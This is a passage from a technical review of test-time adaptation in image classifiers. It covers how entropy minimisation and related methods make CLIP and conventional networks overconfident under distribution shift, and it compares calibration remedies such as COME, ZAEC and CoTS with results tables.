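Eastwood and colleagues do not report average confidence in their results tables, but this formula gives an estimate. The table below lists the estimates for the CIFAR benchmarks and for their experiment on the *WILDS* tumour patches, in which they trained a network on one hospital's data and adapted it to each of the other four.

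| Change in percentage points | Accuracy | Confidence (estimated) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: unadapted to normalisation | +22.6 | +5.6 | −17.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C: normalisation to Tent | +6.2 | +7.8 | +1.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C: unadapted to normalisation | +20.2 | +13.3 | −6.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C: normalisation to Tent | +9.4 | +22.6 | +13.2 |
| Tumour patches: unadapted to normalisation | +28.2 | +0.9 | −27.3 |
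| Tumour patches: normalisation to pseudo-labelling | +6.6 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Recomputing the normalisation statistics raised accuracy much more than confidence in all three cases. The training that followed raised confidence more than accuracy on both CIFAR benchmarks, but not on the tumour patches. The normalised model's average confidence on the patches was already about 97.5%, so it had little room to rise, while accuracy improved from 84.0% to 90.6%.

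This suggests a rough test of whether pushing a model to full confidence will raise or lower its ECE. At full confidence, the ECE is 1 minus the new accuracy, so it improves only if the new accuracy is higher than 1 minus the old ECE. On the tumour patches, this threshold was 86.5%, and both pseudo-labelling (90.6%) and SHOT-IM (89.9%) exceeded it. No entropy-based method exceeded the 88.8% threshold on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, the threshold of 87.5% was out of reach because the source model scored only 76.4% on clean images. The results on corrupted handwritten digits, an easy task, also fit this pattern. SHOT-IM reached 97.3% accuracy there, with an ECE of 2.3%, compared with 4.1% for normalisation alone.

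The results for single corruptions are similar. Compared with normalisation alone, Tent lowered the ECE on only three of the 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions. All three were types of noise, and Tent raised accuracy on them by 12 or 13 points. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised the ECE on all 19 corruptions.

Confidence may become less useful even when the ECE falls. The pseudo-labelled tumour model had an ECE of 8.8%, its best result, but its estimated average confidence was above 99%. It was wrong on about one patch in eleven, and a laboratory could not identify many of those patches with an ordinary confidence threshold.

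### Rising confidence with unchanged predictions

Averages over a whole test set mix images whose predicted class changed during adaptation with images whose predicted class stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues separated these two groups in experiments with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. CLIP can classify images without training on the classes in question. It compares an image's features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. These "zero-shot" predictions were the unadapted baseline.

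The experiment used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs that standard models tend to misclassify, and covered several ways of adapting CLIP:

- TPT makes altered copies of each test image, keeps those with low-entropy predictions, and tunes the text prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction.
- TPS minimises the same loss but shifts the text features directly.
- TDA involves no gradient steps. It stores the features of earlier test images and uses them to adjust later predictions.
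- DPE gradually updates a reference point for each class, in both image and text features.

The results below are only for images on which the adapted model and zero-shot CLIP predicted the same class.

| Method | Share of images (%) | Change in confidence (points) | Change in entropy (nats) | Change in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDA | 89.9 | +8.8 | −0.35 | +8.6 |
| TPT | 82.9 | +12.9 | −0.50 | +10.5 |
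| DPE | 61.2 | +29.5 | −1.21 | +19.2 |
| TPS | 65.9 | +29.7 | −1.28 | +20.3 |

Jiang and colleagues call this prediction-preserving sharpening. Accuracy on these images cannot change, so the higher ECE must come entirely from the new probabilities. This is the real case most like the scaled logits in the worked example, although adaptation can also reorder the lower-ranked classes.

The ECE rose by less than confidence did, especially for TPS and DPE. If zero-shot CLIP had been overconfident in every bin, the ECE would have risen by at least as much as confidence. It must therefore have been underconfident on some of these images, and part of the increase in confidence corrected this.

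On some datasets, that correction outweighs the harm. Zero-shot CLIP is underconfident at most confidence levels on Caltech101, a set of everyday object photographs. DPE raised its confidence there and cut the ECE from 5.07% to 1.69%. Jiang and colleagues tested five methods on 15 datasets with their main CLIP model, and adaptation lowered the ECE in 13 of the 75 combinations. Eight of those 13 were on Caltech101 and a dataset of pet breeds, where zero-shot CLIP was most accurate.

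In the other 62 combinations, the ECE rose. Jiang and colleagues found that larger average falls in entropy were associated with larger increases in ECE across datasets and methods. On ImageNet-A, they also sorted individual images by how much their entropy had changed. Among images whose entropy fell, larger falls were associated with a wider gap between the gain in confidence and the gain in accuracy. The remaining images showed no consistent relationship.

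Amin and Kim (2024), in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms*, found much the same in a conventional image classifier. They tested Tent, ETA (a version of Tent that gives more weight to reliable and novel images) and T3A, which classifies images by their similarity to class averages built from low-entropy features. On the art images of Office-Home, the unadapted network had an entropy of 0.99 bits and an ECE of 31.3%. The figures were 0.78 bits and 32.8% with Tent, and 0.25 bits and 43.3% with T3A. The ranking was the same on the clip-art and product images, where the lowest entropy again came with the highest ECE. T3A does not use gradient descent, so a method can cause overconfidence without minimising entropy as a training loss. However, Amin and Kim accept that lower entropy sometimes improves calibration.

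### How widespread the problem is in CLIP adaptation

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest comparison. They built a benchmark called TTA-VLM to test adaptation methods under the same conditions, and measured the ECE with 20 bins on ImageNet, four of its variants, and ten specialised datasets covering subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images. The table gives some of their results for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

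| Method | How it adapts | ECE, specialised datasets (%) | ECE, ImageNet datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | No adaptation | 5.70 | 6.07 |
| C-TPT | TPT with an added term that spreads the text features of the classes further apart | 6.61 | 12.01 |
| DynaPrompt | Tunes prompts from a changing collection | 7.42 | 12.27 |
| TDA | Stores features of earlier images | 9.21 | 11.53 |
| TPT | Minimises the entropy of the average prediction | 11.30 | 16.44 |
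| R-TPT | Minimises the entropy of each view separately | 11.32 | 15.58 |
| TPS | Shifts text features using TPT's loss | 21.16 | 36.50 |
| ECALP | Spreads labels through a graph of images and prompts | 32.21 | 52.95 |

Every method Sheng and colleagues measured had a higher average ECE than zero-shot CLIP on both groups of datasets. C-TPT raised it least on the specialised datasets, by 0.91 points, and TDA raised it least on the ImageNet group, by 5.46 points. The only improvement on the five ImageNet datasets was TDA's on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renderings, where ECE fell from 0.98% to 0.88%. R-TPT roughly doubled the ECE on the specialised datasets, though the paper describes its effect as modest.

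Each of these methods raised accuracy by less than 4 points on average, too little to offset the large gains in confidence. Sheng and colleagues attribute the damage to overconfidence, and the results for ECALP, which does not train on entropy, fit that explanation well. ECALP had both the highest accuracy on the specialised datasets, 59.4%, and the highest ECE. On the ImageNet group, its accuracy was 46.1% and its ECE was 52.95%, close to the limit of 53.9% at that accuracy.

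TPT and TPS minimise the same loss, yet TPS increased the ECE nearly three times as much on both groups of datasets. The choice of loss therefore explains only part of the miscalibration. What a method updates, and by how much, seems at least as important.

TPT may have a further problem. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) points out that prompt tuning adapts to the average prediction over altered copies of an image but then predicts from the original. This average is usually less certain than the predictions that go into it. If one copy gives a confident "cat" and another a confident "dog", the average is split evenly between them. Lowering the entropy of the average can therefore make the individual predictions even more confident.

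R-TPT partly tests the effect of averaging, because it minimises the entropy of each copy separately. Its ECE was almost the same as TPT's on the specialised datasets and about 0.9 points lower on the ImageNet group. The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because R-TPT also combines several copies when it makes its final prediction. Still, removing the average from the loss clearly did not restore CLIP's original calibration.

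## Ways to limit or correct the overconfidence

Remedies for overconfidence change either the loss or the output probabilities. A new loss can stop adaptation from pushing every prediction towards certainty, and may also change the accuracy. Softening the probabilities afterwards by rescaling them is simpler and leaves every predicted class unchanged. However, it doesn't alter the updates, so if a model adapts online, its predictions before rescaling keep getting more confident.

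### COME

*COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss that can replace entropy in Tent and similar methods. The loss adds an extra outcome to the list of classes, for cases where there is too little evidence to tell which class is correct.

Softmax probabilities do not show how much evidence there is. Adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged, so COME also uses the size of the logits. It treats their exponentials as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. The larger the parameters, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around its average. For one image with K classes, the calculation runs as follows:

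1. Exponentiate each logit aₖ to get αₖ = exp(aₖ), and add these up to get S.
2. Subtract 1 from each to get the evidence for that class, eₖ = αₖ − 1.
3. Divide by S to get a belief mass for each class, bₖ = eₖ / S, and an uncertainty mass, u = K / S. Together they add up to 1.
4. Lower the entropy of all K + 1 masses, −Σₖ bₖ log bₖ − u log u.

The average of the Dirichlet distribution, αₖ / S, is exactly the softmax probability, so the source model needs no retraining.

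With logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, and their sum S is 10. The evidence is 5, 2 and 0, which gives belief masses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 and an uncertainty mass u of 0.3. The entropy of these four masses is 1.03 nats. It can fall to zero if all the mass moves either to one class or to u.

In practice the mass would rarely move to u. Source models are usually overconfident already, so the top class starts with more mass than u, and minimising entropy moves the rest to that class. Zhang and colleagues therefore try to keep u close to its value before adaptation. They show that the length of the logit vector, ‖a‖, bounds u, and they treat that length as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient can then turn the logit vector but does not push it to grow longer.

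Fixing the length of the logit vector prevents adaptation from lowering entropy by multiplying all the logits by the same factor. In the example, the vector has a length of 2.10. The most confident three-class vector of that length has logits of about 1.72, −0.86 and −0.86, so confidence cannot exceed about 0.87.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on confidence. If u₀ is the uncertainty mass before adaptation and u stays within δ of it, then

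confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−K / (u₀ − δ)))

The ceiling is lower for images that were more uncertain at the start, but it does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy, and it can be too high to limit overconfidence in practice. With δ = 0, the ceiling in the example is 0.9999, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is indistinguishable from 1. The proof in the appendix defines u with log S in place of S, which gives a more useful ceiling of 0.83 in the example, but the proof assumes that no logit is negative. Fixing the length in the gradient does not enforce the condition on u, because all images share the same scales and shifts, and a step that changes the direction of one image's logit vector can still lengthen another's.

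The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Zhang and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to ImageNet-C at the highest severity and changed only the loss. In the table, EATA is ETA plus a penalty on changes to important weights. SAR also skips high-entropy images and resets the model when it detects a failure.

| ImageNet-C, severity 5 (%) | Accuracy, entropy loss | Accuracy, COME | False positive rate, entropy loss | False positive rate, COME |
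|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.8 | 61.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 |
| EATA | 62.1 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 63.8 |
| SAR | 54.2 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 63.8 |

The unadapted model had an accuracy of 39.8% and a false positive rate of 67.5%. Almost two thirds of Tent's gain from COME came on snow and frost, where the entropy loss had left Tent less accurate than the unadapted model. On snow, COME raised Tent's accuracy from 10.5% to 58.7%. The average gain on the other 13 corruptions was about 3.5 points. COME added about one second to a run of roughly two minutes.

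The false positive rate is the share of correct predictions flagged when the threshold is strict enough to flag 95% of the wrong ones. A laboratory using Tent with COME would therefore have to recheck about two thirds of the correct predictions to catch 95% of the errors. The rate does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks its predictions by confidence. Squaring every confidence, for example, would change the ECE but not the false positive rate. These results show that COME improves the ranking a little, but not whether it improves calibration.

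An ablation with Tent separates the two ingredients.

| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst accuracy on one corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 52.8 | 10.6 |
| Entropy of belief and uncertainty masses | 52.7 | 10.4 |
| Ordinary entropy, fixed logit length | 60.9 | 25.5 |
| Both changes | 61.2 | 51.7 |

The Dirichlet reading did not help by itself, and fixing the length produced nearly all of the mean gain. Combining the two worked much better on the worst corruption, so the extra uncertainty mass seems to help where adaptation is most likely to fail.

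### Training towards another prediction

The entropy of a prediction is lowest when the model is certain, whatever the image. A loss that compares two predictions can instead reach its minimum at any level of confidence, as long as the predictions agree.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen et al., 2024) presents EATA-C, which compares the full network's predictions with those of smaller networks made by randomly leaving out parts of it. Disagreement indicates uncertainty in the model, which adaptation can reduce. If both predict class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is zero and doesn't push the highest probability up further.

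Tan and colleagues treat uncertainty in the image itself separately, because adaptation cannot make a badly blurred picture clear. When the full network and its parts predict different labels, they assume the image lies near a boundary between classes, and a second term raises its entropy. When the labels agree, that term lowers the entropy. They report better accuracy and calibration than EATA with no additional backward passes. However, the full network and its parts can agree on a wrong class, in which case the second term makes the error more confident.

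Amin and Kim built their method, certainty distillation, around a teacher and a student that start as copies of the same network. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities after the method has softened them by dividing the logits by a temperature. Each image gets its own temperature, and two signals raise it:

- The teacher's entropy is high compared with the average entropy on the source data.
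- The logit vector is short compared with the typical length on the source data.

The second signal detects cases that entropy misses. In a two-class illustration, one image's scores of 0.92 and 0.0002 give an entropy of 0.86 bits, while another's scores of 6.1 and 6.5 give 0.97 bits. Judged by entropy alone, the first image would seem more reliable, although its features barely resemble either class. The method changes the loss and, after each update, also rescales the output by dividing the student's logits by the average temperature.

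On Office-Home, averaged over its four image styles, certainty distillation cut the ECE from 19.8% to 6.2%, while Tent raised it to 21.1%. Certainty distillation reached 67.2% accuracy, compared with 66.5% before adaptation and 68.4% for Tent. The method needs two statistics that the developer must have saved from the source data. It also softens the predictions for every image, because its lowest temperature is 1.2. On the one Office-Home style where the unadapted model was already well calibrated, the ECE rose from 0.2% to 0.7%.

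### A different loss for prompt tuning

*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, from August 2026, replaces the loss in test-time prompt tuning (TPT). It keeps the average prediction over altered copies of an image, but uses it as a target for the original image instead of lowering its entropy. If q is the average and p is the prediction for the original image, the loss is

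L = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is zero when the two are equal. If the model labels half the copies "cat" and half "dog", the loss pulls its prediction for the original towards an even split.

Before averaging, the method rescales each copy's prediction with a temperature that falls linearly from 10 at zero confidence to 0.1 at full confidence, so only predictions with a confidence above about 0.91 become sharper. A prediction with a confidence of 0.6 gets a temperature of about 4, which softens it heavily.

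On ten specialised datasets, the new method lowered TPT's average ECE from 11.67% to 3.65%, below zero-shot CLIP's 4.67%, and raised accuracy from 64.6% to 65.7%. In the ablation, the new loss helped more than the temperatures did, lowering the ECE to 6.18% on its own, compared with 8.70% for the temperatures alone. On four variants of ImageNet, the ECE fell from 11.99% to 3.55%, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

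Separate results for correct and incorrect predictions are more informative than the overall averages. On a dataset of textures, the mean confidence of wrong predictions was 0.609 with entropy minimisation and 0.355 with the new method. The mean confidence of the new method's correct predictions was 0.731.

| Average change in entropy | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | −0.50 | −0.44 |
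| Divergence from the average | −0.25 | +0.14 |

Entropy minimisation raised the model's confidence in right and wrong predictions almost equally. The new loss raised confidence in the right ones less and lowered it in the wrong ones, without using labels. The model's predictions for altered copies of an image apparently disagree more often when it is wrong about that image. That may not hold in every field, since an alteration harmless in a holiday photograph could remove the detail that matters in a tissue slide. The paper lists this dependence on suitable alterations as a limitation, and does not establish how sensitive the method is to the temperature range.

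### Temperature scaling and its need for labels

Rescaling after adaptation starts from ordinary temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* called the simplest remedy for miscalibration and often the most effective. It divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(aₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 softens the prediction, and one below 1 sharpens it. The usual way to choose T is to minimise the average of −log p over a labelled validation set, where p is the predicted probability of the true class.

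In the earlier example of doubled logits, the true shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the model predicted 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, for an average loss of 1.02 nats. At T = 2 the predictions match the true shares and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.90 nats. Computing this loss requires labels, and minimising entropy instead would drive T to zero.

Fitting T on labelled source data is a possible substitute, but according to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), such a temperature often fails to transfer when the data change. Jiang and colleagues found this with TDA, where a source-fitted temperature raised the ECE on ImageNet-R from 1.50% to 10.95%, although it reduced the average ECE of TPT on four ImageNet variants from 12.09% to 6.74%.

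Another problem is that a single temperature may suit the start of a stream but not the end. Nam and colleagues ran a fixed model through 15 corruptions in turn and compared its first 1,000 predictions with its last 1,000. The ECE was about 20% both times, but the pattern of errors across confidence levels differed markedly. If the model keeps adapting, it changes along with the data.

### Restoring the entropy from before adaptation

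ZAEC (zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration), which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the missing labels with the unadapted model's own uncertainty. It runs both models on each image and compares the two entropies. If adaptation has not lowered the entropy, ZAEC leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise, it finds the smallest temperature T ≥ 1 at which

H(softmax(a / T)) = entropy before adaptation

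where a is the adapted model's logit vector. Entropy rises steadily with T, so there is only one solution, and ZAEC finds it by repeatedly halving a search interval.

Suppose adaptation has doubled the logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0, lowering the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. A temperature of 1.75 raises it to 0.85, which is too low, and 2.5 raises it to 0.96, which is too high. The search converges on T = 2, which restores the original probabilities exactly.

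The recovery is exact only because adaptation changed nothing but the scale. If it had also swapped the top two classes, ZAEC would have returned 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, giving the new top class the confidence of the old one whether or not the new prediction was better supported.

Jiang and colleagues tested ZAEC with five ways of adapting CLIP. The table gives average ECEs for their main model. SaLS is an earlier correction that shrinks the adapted logits until their range matches that of zero-shot CLIP. DLAE adjusts the logits directly.

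| ECE (%) | ImageNet variants: adapted | SaLS | ZAEC | ImageNet and ten specialised datasets: adapted | SaLS | ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 12.09 | 9.97 | 5.64 | 9.31 | 7.61 | 4.67 |
| TPS | 28.47 | 25.10 | 8.19 | 24.29 | 20.23 | 7.39 |
| TDA | 10.93 | 9.33 | 5.59 | 7.47 | 6.14 | 4.36 |
| DPE | 22.37 | 18.09 | 6.68 | 17.24 | 11.61 | 4.50 |
| DLAE | 21.47 | 16.69 | 6.67 | 13.43 | 8.34 | 3.84 |

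ZAEC had the lowest average calibration error in every row, including lower than source-fitted temperature scaling. But zero-shot CLIP averaged 4.97% on the variants and 4.27% on the other datasets, and ZAEC had a lower error than zero-shot CLIP in only one of the ten cases. ZAEC mostly returns the model to its original calibration while keeping the gain in accuracy.

Restoring the pre-adaptation calibration is a mistake when adaptation has improved calibration. On Caltech101, where DPE had corrected zero-shot CLIP's underconfidence, ZAEC raised the ECE from 1.69% to 5.38%. Jiang and colleagues present this as a boundary case, but their tables contain others. ZAEC raised the ECE in 12 of the 13 combinations of method and dataset where adaptation had lowered it, and lowered the ECE in all 62 where adaptation had worsened calibration.

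A user without labels cannot tell which group a new dataset belongs to. In these tests, ZAEC helped more often than it hurt, and it never hurt by more than 3.7 points. Full restoration worked best on the two datasets where Jiang and colleagues also tried restoring only part of the lost entropy.

### Matching confidence in prompt tuning

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to prompt tuning. Its method, CoTS, matches the top probability instead of the entropy. Liang and colleagues first ran a cruder test that kept the class TPT predicted but reported zero-shot CLIP's confidence for the image. That alone reduced the ECE considerably, which supports the view that most of the damage comes from inflated confidence. However, the test may pair TPT's predicted class with CLIP's confidence in a different class.

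CoTS fits a temperature T for each image, which keeps the class and its confidence in one distribution. TPT makes 64 versions of the image, including the original. CoTS selects about six of the most confident altered copies and adjusts T for 50 steps to minimise the squared difference between adapted and zero-shot confidence on them. It then applies T to the original. Fitting T on the original image alone worked less well.

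A second version, E-CoTS, also averages the prediction for the original with those for the selected copies to improve accuracy. The comparison below includes C-TPT and three methods that add similar terms to TPT's loss (O-TPT, A-TPT and SoC).

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet and ten specialised datasets (%) | ECE (%) | Accuracy, ImageNet variants (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.95 | 4.33 | 57.22 | 4.98 |
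| TPT | 65.19 | 11.30 | 60.74 | 11.90 |
| C-TPT | 64.57 | 5.23 | 59.25 | 6.67 |
| O-TPT | 64.05 | 4.77 | 57.51 | 4.97 |
| A-TPT | 64.12 | 4.33 | 58.20 | 4.34 |
| SoC | 63.95 | 4.31 | 58.12 | 4.87 |
| CoTS | 65.19 | 4.28 | 60.74 | 5.30 |
| E-CoTS | 65.22 | 4.31 | 62.95 | 5.38 |

The four added terms improve calibration largely by undoing TPT's accuracy gains. SoC's average accuracy on the first group of datasets is the same as that of zero-shot CLIP, so a user could get much the same result by not adapting. CoTS keeps all of TPT's accuracy at a similar ECE. It also reduced the ECE of TPS on the ImageNet variants from 27.16% to 6.67%.

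### When the unadapted model is a poor reference

ZAEC and CoTS both rely on the unadapted model being well calibrated on the target data. This is usually true of zero-shot CLIP, which has an average ECE of 4% to 5%, but not of conventional classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites earlier work in which calibration deteriorated along with accuracy as the data shifted, and the fixed model that Nam and colleagues tested had an ECE near 20%. Restoring such a model's original uncertainty can also bring back its calibration error.

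How much error returns depends on how far accuracy has risen in the meantime. Suppose the unadapted model was overconfident in every bin and the correction returns average confidence to its old level. Then

remaining overconfidence = old ECE − gain in accuracy

The table applies this to Tent, using the CIFAR results of Eastwood and colleagues and the Office-Home results of Amin and Kim.

| Percentage points | ECE before adaptation | Accuracy gained with Tent | Overconfidence after restoring (estimated) | Tent's ECE, uncorrected |
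|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 28.2 | 28.8 | −0.6 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 19.4 | 29.6 | −10.2 | 25.7 |
| Office-Home | 19.8 | 1.9 | +17.9 | 21.1 |

On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy happened to rise by almost exactly the original overconfidence, so the original confidence would now be about right on average. On CIFAR-100-C the corrected model would be underconfident, and on Office-Home nearly all of the original overconfidence would remain. These are average gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE could be larger. Jiang and colleagues tested ZAEC only on CLIP, so its performance on models like these is unknown.

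Certainty distillation avoids the objection by taking its reference from the entropy of the source data. Its ECE of 6.2% on Office-Home is far below the estimate in the table. Eastwood and colleagues avoid training on confidence altogether by restoring the source features.

SICL, a method by Nam and colleagues, estimates confidence from how consistently the adapted model classifies variants of the same image. It makes these variants inside the network by adding random noise to the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer. This changes properties such as colour and contrast but leaves the pattern within each channel intact. The initial confidence is the share of variants that receive the same class as the original, so 17 matches out of 20 would give 0.85. SICL then lowers this value by a factor meant to guard against a model that responds to style more than content.

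The procedure needs only forward passes and works with any adaptation method. Nam and colleagues report that it reduced calibration error by an average of 13 points relative to conventional calibration methods. When they applied noise to the pattern instead of the channel statistics, the calibration error was more than four times as high.

Consistent predictions are not necessarily correct, since a model can assign the same wrong class to every variant of an input. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can no longer separate content from style needs better adaptation, because calibration cannot correct its predictions.

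## When a severe shift destroys the separation between classes

Calibration cannot repair a model that has grouped the target data wrongly. Whether entropy minimisation finds the right groups depends largely on where the source model places the target data before adaptation begins.

### The class-separation assumption

Eastwood and colleagues state an assumption that is implicit in most source-free methods. The unadapted model must already map the target inputs to reasonably well-separated clusters in feature space, and the inputs in each cluster must mostly share a class. If this holds, adaptation only has to tighten the clusters.

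Entropy minimisation starts to fail when a shift mixes the classes together. Errors on individual images matter less, as Press and colleagues found when they adapted a model only on images it had misclassified.

Suppose a single feature z separates two classes. Images of class A lie near −2, images of class B lie near +2, and the model gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), which puts the boundary at 0. A shift then moves the A images to about 0.5 and the B images to about 1.5. The model now labels everything B, with 73% confidence for the A images and 95% for the B images. Moving the A images back across the boundary could eventually make their entropy just as low, but would first raise it from 0.58 nats to 0.69. Gradient descent follows the direction that reduces entropy, so it pushes both groups further to the right, and the model becomes more confident in its wrong labels for the A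 images.

Nielen and colleagues saw something similar on the *WILDS* tumour patches. In one failed adaptation, more than half of the tumour patches had crossed into the region for normal tissue, and entropy minimisation tightened the merged group as if it were one class. They point out that inputs with similar features receive similar gradients, so the updates refine whole groups rather than correcting individual images.

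Self-training, in which the model learns from its own pseudo-labels, can also fail when clusters are well separated but lie in the wrong places. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) constructs a case in which the classes are perfectly separable and the source model makes no mistakes on the source data, yet it gets every target input wrong, both before and after self-training. Two tight clusters that had swapped places would behave this way. The swap would not show up in the entropy, which stays the same when two probabilities are exchanged. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) derives conditions under which self-training provably ends at random performance on the target data. These results prove that self-training can fail, but they don't show how often real shifts cause it to.

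### Why a change of colour can be enough

People recognise a letter by its shape and hardly notice its colours, but a network has to compute the shape from differences in brightness, using filters learned on the source images. Eastwood and colleagues examined a first-layer filter that detected horizontal edges in the network's training images, which showed white characters against black. On pink characters against green, the filter responded to similar patterns of light and dark, but these no longer corresponded to horizontal edges. Later layers build on such filters. When Eastwood and colleagues gave the characters a crystal texture, the distribution of activations changed in every layer.

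Swapping black and white shows why batch-normalisation adaptation may not help. Let a first-layer filter with weights w compute

y = w·x + b

for a patch x of pixel values between 0 and 1. Inverting the image replaces x with 1 − x, so y becomes a constant minus its old value. Recomputing the mean μ and standard deviation σ removes the constant, but the normalised output is now −(y − μ)/σ, the exact negative of what it was (except near the borders of the image). The activation function that follows sets negative values to zero. The network therefore discards much of what it used to keep, and keeps much of what it used to discard. A person reads black on white as easily as white on black.

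### Measuring severity

Eastwood and colleagues measure the severity of a shift by how low the model's accuracy is after batch-normalisation adaptation. They prefer this to accuracy before adaptation because some shifts cause very low accuracy at first but are easy to fix. For example, their network classified only 4.5% of fog-covered characters correctly, but updating the normalisation statistics alone raised that to 69.0%.

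This definition does not depend on how strong the change looks to a person. Nielen and colleagues note that changes of scanner or stain can be hard to see. The definition also differs from the five severity levels of the corruption benchmarks, which set how much damage an image receives.

Accuracy is only a proxy for class separation, though probably a fair one. Press and colleagues found that, before adaptation, datasets with higher accuracy also had better-clustered features, but the Silhouette score they used does not measure whether the members of a cluster share a class. Computing accuracy requires target labels, so the definition is more useful for sorting experiments than for helping a hospital decide what to do.

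### The EMNIST-DA experiment

Eastwood and colleagues created EMNIST-DA, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes, with 13 shifts. Some shifts add noise, blur, fog or stray lines. Five, including sky, bricks and grass, change the colours of both the character and its background. They chose the shifts to give a wide range of starting accuracies, and included several that make the source model fail but are conceptually simple to undo.

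They trained a five-layer network on clean characters and adapted it offline to each shifted test set, with 400 unlabelled images per class. As in their CIFAR experiments, they did five runs and tuned the learning rates on labelled target images. They did not test Tent here.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five runs. BNM-IM adds a term to SHOT-IM's loss that pulls the mean and variance of each feature towards the values stored from the source data.

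| Method | All 13 shifts: accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Sky, most severe: accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Shot noise, mildest: accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 29.5 ± 0.5 | 30.8 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 42.6 ± 3.5 | 78.5 ± 0.7 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 30.3 ± 1.1 | 3.7 ± 0.7 | 52.4 ± 4.9 | 84.9 ± 0.2 | 4.9 ± 0.3 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 50.0 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 0.6 | 2.7 ± 0.4 | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.1 | 16.4 ± 0.1 |
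| BNM-IM | 63.7 ± 2.2 | 35.6 ± 2.2 | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 90.2 ± 1.1 | 86.5 ± 0.1 | 13.0 ± 0.1 |
| SHOT-IM | 70.3 ± 3.7 | 29.6 ± 3.7 | 24.0 ± 7.5 | 76.0 ± 7.5 | 86.3 ± 0.1 | 13.7 ± 0.1 |
| SHOT | 80.0 ± 4.4 | 19.7 ± 4.4 | 55.1 ± 23.5 | 42.7 ± 23.0 | 86.1 ± 0.1 | 14.8 ± 0.1 |
| Trained on target labels | 86.8 ± 0.6 | 7.3 ± 0.7 | 85.7 ± 0.6 | 7.0 ± 0.5 | 87.3 ± 0.7 | 8.4 ± 1.1 |

On the sky shift, pseudo-labelling scored hardly better than the roughly 2.1% expected from guessing, although its confidence in every prediction was close to 100%. The images could still be classified, since a network trained with target labels reached 85.7%. BUFR, which restores the source features without training on target labels, reached 84.6%.

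Normalisation alone left little to gain on shot noise. The best entropy-based method added 1.6 points, and the ECE rose from 4.9% to 13.0%.

SHOT-IM's average confidence was close to 100% on both shifts, but its accuracy was 86% on one and 24% on the other. A user looking only at confidence could not have told the two models apart.

The results for single shifts, ordered by severity, show where the methods broke down.

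| Accuracy (%) | Unadapted | Normalisation | Pseudo-labelling | SHOT-IM | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 24.0 ± 7.5 | 55.1 ± 23.5 |
| Bricks | 4.2 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 20.5 ± 4.8 | 76.0 ± 0.2 |
| Grass | 2.3 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 42.4 ± 40.9 | 61.8 ± 36.5 |
| Inverse | 5.6 | 8.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 ± 0.4 | 85.1 ± 0.2 |
| Oranges | 26.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 80.5 ± 0.3 | 82.4 ± 0.2 |
| Crystals | 19.7 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 71.5 ± 3.8 | 80.1 ± 0.2 |
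| Stripe | 15.4 | 46.9 | 63.8 | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 85.1 ± 0.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 45.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 | 83.7 ± 0.2 | 83.9 ± 0.2 |
| Fog | 4.5 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 ± 0.1 | 87.0 ± 0.1 |
| Zigzag | 65.0 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 81.0 ± 0.5 | 85.8 ± 0.2 |
| Impulse noise | 36.8 | 76.7 | 79.9 | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 84.4 ± 0.2 |
| Dotted line | 76.2 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 87.1 ± 0.1 | 87.5 ± 0.1 |
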